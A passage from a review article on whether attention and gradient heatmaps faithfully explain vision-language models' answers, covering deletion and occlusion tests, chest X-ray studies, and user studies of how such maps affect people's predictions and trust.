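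In an intervention also reported in the first paper, masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual features even though its shape does not predict correctness. But masking a random 30% of the patches would probably cause some errors too, and the main text doesn't report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the choice of patches.

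### The right evidence and the wrong answer

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared attention inside and outside boxes that people had drawn around the evidence in the image for each question. In the deeper layers of models from several families, evidence patches received more attention than other patches, both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

Attention in the deeper layers located the evidence fairly well. In the later half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's layers, a randomly chosen evidence patch received more attention than a randomly chosen patch from elsewhere in the image 79.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% in the earlier half. Using the best tenth of the layers and cleaning up the map raised the figure to 85.2%. In one error, the attention was on the right text, but the model made a false connection between "logitech" and "nano receiver". The researchers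 suggest this was probably because the two phrases often appear together in training data.

Their remedy shows the model its own map. The program averages attention over the chosen layers, which it finds with about 100 annotated examples. It replaces isolated bright patches by the average of their neighbours and blurs the result. If *e* is the final value at a pixel, between 0 and 1, and *I* is the pixel's original brightness, the new brightness is

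$$I'=\big(0.5+0.5\,e\big)\,I$$

Pixels with no attention drop to half their brightness, and those with the most attention stay unchanged. The model then answers the question again from the altered image. Across eight models and four datasets, where most answers are short pieces of text in a document or photograph, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points.

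The average includes four models from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 families. Their highlights came from Qwen2.5-VL because extracting their own attention caused memory problems, so their gain does not show that their own attention was on the evidence. But the result does not depend on these borrowed maps, since the four models that used attention from their own family improved by 5.5 points on average.

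None of the comparison methods highlighted a random area, which matters because a model may correct some errors after any change to its input. *AnswerMap* included such a control in a similar experiment with Qwen3-VL-4B. Adding a close-up of the region its map marked corrected half of the model's 42 wrong answers on a test of reading text in photographs. A random close-up corrected 38% of them but introduced more new errors, and overall accuracy fell.

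A model can therefore attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly, even when its map is faithful. If a model reads a "7" on a bus as a "1", its wrong answer depends on the digit, so a faithful map should highlight it. Correlating maps with correctness shows whether they can warn of wrong answers, but testing whether an answer depended on the highlighted region requires an intervention.

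### Why changed answers can predict errors

In one of the earliest VQA explanation studies, Goyal and colleagues counted how often occluding part of the input changed the model's answer. In 72% of cases, this count correctly predicted whether the original answer was right, which makes it a useful warning sign. They do not specify whether they hid words, image cells or both.

They also give no base rate. A rule that always predicts the model will answer correctly is right as often as the model is. The best model of this design scored about 58% in the original VQA study, so if accuracy was similar here, counting changed answers was about 14 percentage points more accurate than that rule.

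The number of changed answers contains information that the shape of a map leaves out. Let the lead be the difference between the scores of the model's answer and the runner-up. Hiding a cell changes the answer only if it lowers the lead by more than the whole lead. In this invented example, hiding the cells has the same effects for two questions, but the model's lead is 0.25 for the first and 2 for the second:

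| Hidden cell | Fall in the lead | Value in rescaled map | Answer with a lead of 0.25 | Answer with a lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.8 | 1 | changes | stays |
| Bowl | 0.4 | 0.50 | changes | stays |
| Table | 0.3 | 0.38 | changes | stays |
| Wall | 0.1 | 0.13 | stays | stays |
| Window | 0 | 0 | stays | stays |

The two heatmaps are identical, but three of the five occlusions change the first answer and none changes the second, because the model scored the first answer only slightly higher than the alternative. Answers with small margins are more often wrong. An attention map does not show the margin, since its weights sum to 1 however close the decision was.

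Newer results fit this account. Mann and colleagues had each model answer the same question ten times with some randomness. The share of answers that matched the most common one correlated with correctness at 0.43, and when all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. *AnswerMap* examined cases where Qwen3-VL-4B said an object was present in the image. Deleting a random region changed 11.2% of these answers when the object was absent, but only 1.4% when it was present.

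Stability is still an imperfect guide to reliability. A model that calls a green banana "yellow" because of its language prior may give the same answer whichever part of the image is hidden. A measure based on how often the answer changes under occlusion would then rate this wrong answer as reliable.

### Deleting what the map marks

*AnswerMap* (September 2026) compares several kinds of map by deletion and also proposes its own method, which uses only the probabilities of the model's answers. The program cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands. It shows each band to the model alone and asks whether the object or question in the query is present there. From the scores *z* of "yes" and "no", it computes a probability for each band, then multiplies the values for row *i* and column *j*:

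$$p=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}},\qquad M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

This takes 16 runs of the model, whereas hiding each of the 64 cells in turn takes 65, including one run with the full image. The saving has a cost when the query matches two objects. Suppose that, on a 3-by-3 grid, there is one truck in the top left and another in the bottom right:

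| | Left column: 0.9 | Middle column: 0.1 | Right column: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row: 0.9** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| **Middle row: 0.1** | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| **Bottom row: 0.9** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The map marks all four corners, although two are empty. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

Its first test has the model point to the object in the query. The score is the probability that the cell containing that point has a higher map value than a random cell. On 800 descriptions of objects, the new map scored 0.824 for Qwen3-VL-4B. Gradient-weighted attention, the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues, scored 0.656. Occlusion scored 0.649, and attention from the best layer scored 0.380, which is below chance.

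This test favours the new method because of how the map is built. "Is the truck in this band?" and "Where is the truck?" require nearly the same information, so agreement shows that the model's replies are consistent. It is weaker evidence of how the model answers other questions. Attention does not score poorly in every model, and its best layer in Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.634, well above chance.

The second test is more informative. For questions the model answered correctly, the program greyed out the eight highest-valued cells of each map, an eighth of the image, and ran the model on the same question again. The table shows the share of answers that changed for Qwen3-VL-4B on TextVQA, where the answer is usually text in the photograph, and on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations.

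| Region deleted | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap*'s own map | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token Activation Map | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Adding gradients to attention made a large difference on both datasets. On TextVQA, attention alone found regions that mattered about twice as often as random selection did. On GQA, deleting the regions picked by attention alone changed fewer answers than deleting random regions.

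The new method's lead over occlusion is less certain. On the three other models tested, it was 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 points. With 400 questions, each method's rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the results do not establish that the new map is more accurate. It is, however, over four times faster to compute. Occlusion also has an advantage in this test because it scores each cell by deleting it.

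*AnswerMap* chose the best of 36 attention layers by agreement with the model's pointing on 200 object descriptions, then used the same layer for the deletion test, where another layer might have done better. The paper also does not report how it combined the heads within a layer. If it averaged them, the many other heads could have masked the signal from a few informative ones. It also tested localisation heads chosen separately for each image, which performed no better than chance. But Kang and colleagues had already found that this works much less well than choosing the heads once from many images, so it was not a test of their full method.

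Deletion also cannot distinguish a map that reflects how the model works from one that is a good guess about which part of the image matters. If a photograph contains one sign and the question asks what it says, almost any model will fail once the sign is deleted. A map made by a different model or by a person might pass the test equally well. Passing shows that the answer needed the marked region, but not that the attention or gradient values describe how the model used it.

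### Attention and occlusion on chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, compared complete attention maps with complete occlusion maps. The models answered yes/no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart was enlarged. For most models, they hid each of 256 patches in turn and recorded how much the model's answer lost of its lead over the other answer. They then computed the rank correlation between these losses and the attention each patch received from the last text token, averaged over heads and layers 10 to 20.

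They also measured what share of each map lay inside a box that radiologists had drawn around the finding:

| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion | Occlusion effect inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, fully fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

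In both MedGemma models, the answer depended on the radiologists' region more than the attention map suggested. In Qwen3-VL, it depended on the region less than the map suggested. The region received about a fifth of the model's attention, but hiding patches there accounted for only 3% of the total effect. A doctor would find that map more convincing than MedGemma's, although it is less faithful. The Qwen3-VL maps used a coarser grid of 64 cells, so their percentages are only roughly comparable with the others.

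The positive correlation for LLaVA-RAD means little. The model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect for a map to explain.

The negative correlations are also small. On a second set of X-rays, the MedGemma models' correlations were slightly positive, between 0.053 and 0.061. These results suggest that averaged attention is a poor indicator of which patches matter, but they don't show that models consistently depend on the patches they attend to least.

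The gradient-based maps did no better. For the original MedGemma, the correlation with the absolute size of the occlusion effects was −0.243 for gradient-weighted attention and −0.276 for integrated gradients. In *AnswerMap*, by contrast, gradient-weighted attention found important regions much more often than chance. One possible explanation is that an enlarged heart covers many patches, so hiding one leaves the rest of the outline visible. The effect of each patch may then be tiny, and the occlusion map mostly noise.

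To check their methods, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested two image classifiers trained on X-rays. The classifiers' Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did. But they reported correlations with patch occlusion only for the vision-language models, so this check supports the comparison with radiologists more than the comparison with occlusion. The classifiers' maps also didn't always match the outlines better than the vision-language models' maps did. The brightest point lay inside the outline in 37.5% of cases for one classifier and in 39.7% for the gradient-weighted attention of a fine-tuned MedGemma.

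### Regions that count against the answer

A region can strongly affect the answer by making it less likely. Attention weights cannot show this because they are never negative. Liu and colleagues' faithfulness violation test measures how often this matters by removing the token with the largest score and checking whether the score's sign matches the effect on the answer.

On a standard VQA dataset, raw attention failed in 40% of cases, meaning that removing the token with the most attention made the model more confident in its answer. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient reduced the failure rate to 6%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 27%, and using only its size gave 25%, so both parts were useful.

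The low figure partly reflects a similarity between the method and the test. If *f* is the probability of the answer and α an attention weight, then

$$f(\alpha)-f(0)\approx \alpha\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\alpha}$$

The product of an attention weight and its gradient is a linear estimate of the effect of setting that weight to 0. Liu and colleagues removed a token in three ways, by setting the attention weights on it to 0, deleting it, or replacing it with a blank. The reported figures are averages over all three.

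Standard deletion tests can miss cases where an attention map gives its top token the wrong sign. In LXMERT and one other VQA model, raw attention had this error in about 40% of cases, yet it scored about as well as gradient-weighted attention, or better, on two common deletion measures. Those measures remove many tokens at once, so the wrong sign on one token has little effect on the total.

An average can also hide differences between inputs. According to *AnswerMap*, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* that the faithfulness of attention varies between inputs, and that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer. A method's average score would then be a poor guide to whether a particular heatmap is faithful.

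### A case where masking attention breaks the answer

The strongest result in favour of attention comes from a model with a component trained to look for evidence. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) added what they call a visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B. The model first generates a statement of what to check in the image. Guided by that statement, the grounder attends to the image and produces 32 tokens of visual information, which the model uses to continue reasoning.

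They tested the grounder's attention on V* Bench, a set of questions about fine details and relative positions:

| Image regions masked | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | – |
| The same number, at random | 77.7% | −6.1 |
| Those with the most grounder attention | 36.5% | −47.3 |

The random control makes this much stronger evidence than the fall of 8 to 11 points in the study by Mann and colleagues. The analysis does not include the number of regions masked, so the size of the fall is hard to compare with other experiments.

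The grounder also differs from the attention heads in an ordinary model. During training, Zhu and colleagues rewarded it when its attention matched a map from SigLIP, a separate image-text model, and the final answer was correct. Its attention was therefore likely to fall on relevant objects. Masking the regions that SigLIP marks would have been a useful control. If accuracy had fallen just as much, the result would show that the grounder had learned to find the evidence in a photograph, but it would show little about how this model uses that evidence.

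### What could reconcile the results

The choice of heads probably explains part of the disagreement. Mann and colleagues averaged over all heads, as did the X-ray study, while the visual grounder is a single component with one purpose. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, masking the heads that attended most strongly to the relevant region lowered accuracy at locating objects far more than masking heads chosen by earlier methods. A fair test of attention maps would select heads using one set of questions, then delete the regions those heads mark on a different set.

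Attention sinks are another likely cause. If several of the eight deleted cells contain sinks, the program removes parts of the background and leaves most of the evidence in place. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) identified sinks in ten models as image tokens whose keys point in a similar direction to the key of the text's own sink. Reducing this similarity removed the sinks from the map by returning their attention to the text sink, and it left the models' answers unchanged. Cropping the region with the most attention in the cleaned map and adding it to the model's reasoning raised accuracy on questions about fine detail by 4.3 points on average, which suggests that the cleaned maps contain useful information about location.

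Redundant evidence can make a faithful map fail a deletion test. Suppose one photograph shows the same brand name on two labels, and another question requires comparing two cups. The numbers are the probability of the correct answer:

| What the model sees | Brand name on two labels | Comparison of two cups |
|---|---|---|
| Complete image | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First label or cup hidden | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Second label or cup hidden | 0.9 | 0.2 |
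| Both hidden | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only the first visible | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Hiding one label at a time gives each label a score of 0, although the model needs at least one of them. A map that highlights both labels would therefore appear to disagree with occlusion. A method that shows one region at a time has the opposite problem with the cups, because one cup is not enough for a comparison.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu et al., 2026) addresses this by searching for combinations of regions. Its program, TRACE, samples many sets with a fixed number of regions, shows the model only the regions in each set, and keeps the sets that make the answer most probable. It then samples the regions that recur in these sets more often and repeats the process. For object questions that the model had answered wrongly, intervening on the chosen regions corrected 94.44%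 of the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96% of those of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Because TRACE uses the model's own responses to find influential regions, its high success rate is partly a result of that optimisation. The results still show that a small set of regions can be enough to reverse a yes/no answer.

Masked images look unlike the photographs a model learned from, so an answer may change just because the image looks odd. Two checks suggest that this is not the main explanation. *AnswerMap*'s results on TextVQA hardly changed when the regions were blurred instead of turned grey. Blurring changed 54.0% of answers for its own map and 19.3% for attention. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried different fills for the hidden patches, and none produced a positive correlation.

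But another result from *AnswerMap* shows that partial deletion is hard to interpret. Among the questions that Qwen3-VL-4B still answered correctly when the whole image was deleted, removing only the marked eighth changed 22% of the answers, while removing a random region changed 2.4%. The model may guess correctly from its language prior when it has no image, but answer incorrectly from a different piece of text when most of the photograph remains. The marked region can therefore affect an answer without being necessary for it, and whether the answer "depends" on the region varies with what input is left.

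## What people learn from the maps

A faithful map is of little use if the viewer draws the wrong conclusion from it. People might use a map to find a fault in a model, to predict the model's answer, or to decide whether to trust an answer. An engineer looking for a fault can spend an hour on one photograph and test each idea by changing the model, while a doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis may have less than a minute and cannot change the model.

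### The missing knife

Jaunet and colleagues built the interactive tool VisQA to find faults. It gives an overview of a small two-stream model's attention heads, coloured by k-number, and lets users type new questions and switch heads off.

The main example is a photograph with a knife near the bottom. When asked "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?", the model answered "yes" with more than 95% confidence. "Yes" is the right answer to only 33% of similar questions in the dataset, so a model following a language prior, or the usual answer to such questions, would have said "no".

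The object detector had missed the knife, so it was absent from the model's input. None of the heads linked the word "knife" to a knife, and one linked it to many other objects, mostly fruit. The list of detected boxes alone showed that the knife was missing, and the heatmaps also showed that the model had not found a substitute for it. Neither the list nor the heatmaps explain why the model had such high confidence in "yes".

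Jaunet and colleagues suspected that detection errors were a general problem, so they trained the oracle model described earlier, which receives its objects from human annotations. On questions whose correct answer is rare, the oracle was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 20% for the ordinary model. They then used the oracle's weights as the starting point for training another model on the detector's output. The three models handled the knife as follows:

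| Model | Source of the objects | What a head linked to "knife" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Detector | Many objects, mostly fruit | "yes" |
| Oracle | Human annotations | The knife | "no" |
| Transferred | Detector | Two boxes labelled as handles | "no" |

The handles belonged to the only knife in the picture, so the transferred model had apparently learned to use whatever boxes were available.

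The jump from 20% to 80% shows how much detection errors hurt performance, but it doesn't show that the oracle reasons better. If the question is which animal is on a bench, the annotation "cat" already contains the answer. The transferred model is a fairer test because its input is as noisy as the ordinary model's. On questions with rare answers, it was more accurate than the full-size LXMERT, which has three times as many heads per layer. For the knife, the only evidence is a plausible link and a correct answer. Jaunet and colleagues do not report switching off the head that made the link to see whether the answer changed.

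### Switching off heads

They did run that kind of test in other cases, using VisQA to switch off heads by making their attention weights equal, as in the earlier experiment on the oracle. For the question "Is the person wearing shorts?", the transferred model correctly answered "yes". In the first layer that connects regions with words, one head linked "shorts" to the right box. Switching off all four heads in that layer changed the answer to "no", the most frequent answer to this kind of question. This would be expected if the model had lost track of the objects and fallen back on its language prior.

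A more ambitious case began with a photograph that contained pizza but no knives:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?" | "yes" (wrong) |
| "Are there knives in this image?" | "no" |
| The first question with the two nouns swapped | "no" |

Editing the question had revealed that the model seemed to check only the second noun, and the attention maps then suggested where to look for the cause. The word "and" received little attention in the heads that process the question, while "both" had concentrated attention in 19 heads. With those heads switched off, the model correctly answered "no" whichever noun came first.

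Jaunet and colleagues repeated the intervention on the 34 questions in their evaluation set that contain "and". Accuracy rose from 62% (21 correct answers) to 76% (26). With the words around "and" swapped, it rose from 64% (22) to 74% (25).

A net gain of five questions is weak evidence. Even if the intervention corrected five answers and spoiled none, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in 16. If it corrected seven and spoiled two, a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 18% of the time. There was also no comparison with switching off 19 other heads. Switching off any large group of heads might make a model answer "no" more often, which would help whenever one of the two objects is missing. Testing the model on photographs that contain both objects would show whether it had become better at handling "and" or just more inclined to answer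 "no".

The detector had also missed the hair dryer in the photograph of the woman holding one. When asked what she was holding, the transferred model answered "remote-control". A simple language prior was an unlikely cause, because this was not one of the ten most common answers to the question. Experts using VisQA noticed that some heads linked "holding" and "woman" to boxes labelled "television" and "knob". Switching those heads off changed the answer to "cell phone", which was more common but still wrong. The heads had apparently steered the model towards "remote-control", but a correct answer would have required a box around the hair dryer.

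Some faults can be found without a heatmap. The model correctly answered "mirror" when asked "Is this a mirror or a sofa?", but answered "no" when asked whether there was a mirror in the same image. In the dataset, "mirror" is the right answer to the first question 85% of the time, so the model may have picked it without recognising the object.

### Six experts and 36 judgements

To test whether other people could use the tool, Jaunet and colleagues recruited six experts in deep neural networks who had not worked on it. Each expert had a session of about two hours, which began with training, and then examined six pairs of images and questions. The cases were balanced between successes and failures of the model. VisQA hid the model's answers, and the experts had to judge three things:

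| Judgement | Correct | Approximate number out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model answer correctly? | about 75% | 27 |
| What exactly will it answer? | 61% | 22 |
| Is it exploiting a bias? | 75% | 27 |

If the 36 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 59% to 86% for a score of 75%, and 45% to 75% for a score of 61%. The real uncertainty is larger, because all 36 judgements concern the same few cases and a different choice of photographs could have changed the result. No control group judged the cases without the attention maps, and an expert who knows how such models tend to fail might do well from the photograph and question alone.

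The bias score uses an unusual definition. A model counts as exploiting a bias if it gives a wrong answer that is among the 20% most frequent for that kind of question and the correct answer is among the 20% least frequent. Under this rule, a model that answers "yellow" without using the image is not biased if the banana is yellow, but a model that uses the image and mistakes a green banana for a yellow one could count as biased. The experts' 75% therefore measures how well they recognised this kind of error, which is only indirectly related to whether the model was reasoning.

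The experts agreed that the interactive heatmaps were the most useful part of the tool, but they found it hard to tell how much an attention head influenced the output. They suggested using gradients to show this.

### Predicting what a model will do

Jaunet and colleagues compare their experts' 61% on exact answers with 51% in an earlier experiment, but warn that the two groups of people are too different for a direct comparison. The earlier figure comes from Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), whose paper *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* studied 280 crowd workers and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network. The 51% matches the result for people who saw no explanation.

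Each worker saw a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 images. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer out of 1,000 possible ones. Workers trained on the first 50 images and were tested on the last 50. During training, some workers received feedback after every prediction, and some saw an explanation before predicting. The explanation was an attention map of the image and question, a Grad-CAM map, or a chart that showed the model's confidence in its top five answers but not the answers.

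| Who or what predicts | Success or failure | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers trained with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

The simple rule always predicts success in the first task, and in the second it predicts the model's most common answer to the question. Feedback on 50 examples made workers much better at both tasks. They learned, for instance, that the model was bad at counting and that it answered "What time is it?" with words such as "daytime" instead of a clock time. None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference, whether workers saw them with feedback, without it, or only during training.

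The 280 workers were spread over two tasks, seven questions and many conditions, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, though a large one is unlikely. The maps did contain some information about failures. A small neural network that received the question and a Grad-CAM map predicted success or failure correctly 73% of the time, compared with 65% when it received ordinary image features instead of the map. But the network learned from far more than 50 examples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that when they tried the tasks themselves, they easily saw patterns in the explanations that were not there.

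*Multimodal Explanations* (2018) reports a much better result for a model that produces both a map and a written justification. People saw the image, the question and the correct answer, then judged whether the model had answered correctly, which it had in half the cases. Their judgments were right 57.5% of the time without an explanation, 61.5% with text from a version of the model that produced no map, and 70.0% with both the map and text.

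The text may have helped by revealing the model's answer. In one example, the question is "Is the water calm?" and the justification for "no" mentions waves and foam. Anyone who knows that the correct answer is "yes" can tell from this that the model is wrong, without learning anything about how it works. Since no group saw the map alone, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the map.

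### Explanations that people rate as helpful

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues ran a larger test of failure prediction in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020). They divided 90 participants into six groups of 15. One group never saw an explanation. The others saw maps of attention over the image, maps of attended objects, boxes and text based on human annotations, a map they could redraw themselves, or all of these together. Participants completed 10,513 trials on a recurrent model with attention and saw the model's answer after each prediction.

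All the groups with explanations predicted the model's success or failure more accurately than the control group, but the difference was statistically significant only for questions the model got wrong. The test treats the trials as independent, although each participant contributed more than 100 on average, so its p-values are probably too small. Participants who were more suspicious of the model would also catch more failures, even if the maps contained no useful information.

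Before learning the outcome, participants also rated how helpful each explanation was. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the model was right, but with less accurate ones when it was wrong. People who could redraw the attention map and watch the answer change were the most confident, but they predicted less accurately than other groups. Seeing all the explanations at once brought no further gain, and in interviews participants said the amount of information was overwhelming and some explanations contradicted each other.

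### Maps of regions that may cause errors

A later study from the same research institute, SRI International, explains why attention maps mislead people. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) found that people tend to expect a correct answer when the map highlights the part of the image they would look at themselves. But the maps' average rank correlation with human attention was almost the same for correct answers (0.32) as for wrong ones (0.31), so this is a poor way to predict whether the model is right.

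Newer models have a related problem. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles with several answer options, attention to the correct option had a correlation of 0.34 with answering correctly. But when models were wrong, they attended about equally to the option they chose and the correct one.

Ray and colleagues proposed error maps as a remedy. They trained a second network to predict whether the VQA model would fail, using the image, the question, the attention weights and the scores for the possible answers. Grad-CAM then marks the image regions that contributed most to a prediction of failure. Suppose a user asks what kind of truck is in a photograph, and the model attends to the truck but answers "pickup" instead of "dump". An error map that also highlights the truck warns the user that the model may have attended to the right region but misidentified the truck.

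Crowd workers saw an image and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. One group saw no map, one saw the usual attention map, averaged across heads, and two saw an error map with an improved attention map. One of these two groups saw an improved map from the single head whose maps best separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other saw one from a network trained to imitate human attention. Each group made between 2,250 and 3,960 predictions.

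Overall accuracy can hide a general shift towards optimism or suspicion. The table therefore also lists how often people predicted success when the model was in fact right and when it was wrong, calculated from the published accuracies:

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Predicted success, model right | Predicted success, model wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.2% | 64% | 51% | 13 points |
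| Average attention | 56.9% | 63% | 50% | 13 points |
| Best head and error map | 60.0% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Human-like attention and error map | 60.1% | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

The ordinary attention map did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. With the error maps, the gap in how users judged right and wrong answers grew from 13 to 20 points, so they were not simply more suspicious of every answer. Ray and colleagues describe the improvement as an expected 30%, but overall accuracy rose by only about three percentage points.

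It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the error maps, because both groups that saw them also saw a better attention map. The network behind the error maps predicted failure correctly about 70% of the time, ten percentage points more than the people who saw the maps. Showing its prediction as a plain warning might therefore have helped more than showing it as a map.

Training attention to resemble human attention made the maps more plausible but not much more informative. The correlation with human attention rose to 0.57 for correct answers, but also to 0.54 for wrong ones. Ray and colleagues say they aimed for helpfulness, not faithfulness, and they show that the two can differ greatly. They built an artificial map that highlights the centre of the image when the second network predicts success and random places when it predicts failure. This map scored better than any of the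 real maps on their automatic measure of helpfulness, although it contains no information about which regions the VQA model used.

### Learning what a model is good at

In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could tell which types of question a model handles well. They used two models and four groups of 10 participants. Each participant completed 25 blocks of four questions, one each about an action, an attribute, an object and a count. After every block, they ranked the four types by how well the model seemed to handle them. All groups saw the model's top five answers and their probabilities, and two groups also saw attention maps.

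Both models were best at actions and worst at counting. Towards the end of the experiment, participants' rankings had the following correlations with the true order:

| Model | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Older attention model | 0.757 | 0.805 |
| Model with a transformer | 0.611 | 0.921 |

The second improvement, from 0.611 to 0.921, looks large partly because there are only four types to rank. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the gain is equivalent to about one and a half such swaps. For the transformer model, swapping actions and attributes hardly matters in practice, because its accuracy was 88.4% on actions and 86.6% on attributes. The correlations for the two groups without maps also differed by 0.146, even though the correct order was the same for both models. With ten people in each group, some of the improvement could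 come from differences between participants.

If the result holds up, maps may be better for forming a general impression of a model over 100 examples than for telling whether a particular answer is wrong. The transformer model's attention maps covered whole objects more smoothly than the older model's, which may have made them easier to read.

### Deciding whether to trust an answer

In most of these experiments, people could see the right answer in the photograph. Trust matters more when they need the model's help, as in medicine. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to review chest X-rays with the help of an AI system that suggested one finding per image. All participants had training in reading X-rays but were not radiologists. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each participant judged 20 images in each of four conditions: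 no explanation, a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, or both. All four conditions used the same image classifier, although participants believed they were working with four different systems.

Across all images, none of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. The differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues took into account whether the suggestion was right and how correct the explanation was, as rated by three radiologists. They divided the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations:

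| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **More correct explanation** | Convincing | Misleading |
| **Less correct explanation** | Confusing | Revealing |

In the confusing and misleading cases, people who saw a map were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than people who saw no explanation. In the convincing and revealing cases, a map and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Users cannot know which kind of case they are seeing, so the gains and losses largely cancel out.

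Better maps would not necessarily solve this problem. The radiologists rated whether an explanation was medically correct, not whether it was faithful to the model. A faithful map can highlight the right area even when the model's answer is wrong, as with the misread bus number, and this may lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis.

When the system's suggestion was wrong, people who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only a map. Participants still liked text best and ranked maps last, on average below having no explanation. They estimated the system with maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. This lower opinion of the maps may have kept them from relying too much on the system.

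In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) had 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers each examine X-rays of three patients, mostly for fractures of the arm or hand. Participants first judged an image unaided, then saw a heatmap and could change their minds, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, nor for students when the X-ray showed an abnormality. Participants' trust in the system fell during the study. Because participants served as their own controls, some of the improvement may come from looking at the image again.

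That problem is more serious in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists assessed 912 scans without heatmaps and then the same scans with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about a quarter less time. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps second, and people are likely to be faster and more accurate on a scan they have already seen. A fair comparison would have given half the radiologists the heatmaps first, with a long break between the two sessions, or included a second look without heatmaps.

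These medical systems are mostly image classifiers with a map added, and their results may not carry over to current vision-language models, which can explain themselves in words. Two studies of trust in such models focus on written explanations. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varies the correctness and tone of a model's reasoning about moral questions to see whether people notice errors. In an additional experiment in *Believing without Seeing* (2025), participants judge an answer on its own, then with an explanation, and then with scores for the explanation's quality. The doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study relied too much on text, which is a good reason to study written explanations. However, these two studies do not show how an attention map would affect trust in the same models.

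*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), a study with 200 participants, uses heatmaps for a different task. Participants see a photograph with at least two kinds of object and guess from the heatmap which one the model is focusing on. This tests whether people can read a heatmap, but it doesn't test whether the heatmap is faithful to the model.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated heatmaps the least effective type of explanation overall. One objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others pointed out that the maps emphasised obvious structures and neglected the neighbouring areas, where a surgical mistake is most dangerous.

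Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to form their own impression before switching on the heatmap as a check. That order would at least keep a persuasive map from influencing their first reading. But Rainey and colleagues' participants worked in that order, and the feedback still did not help them when the AI was wrong.
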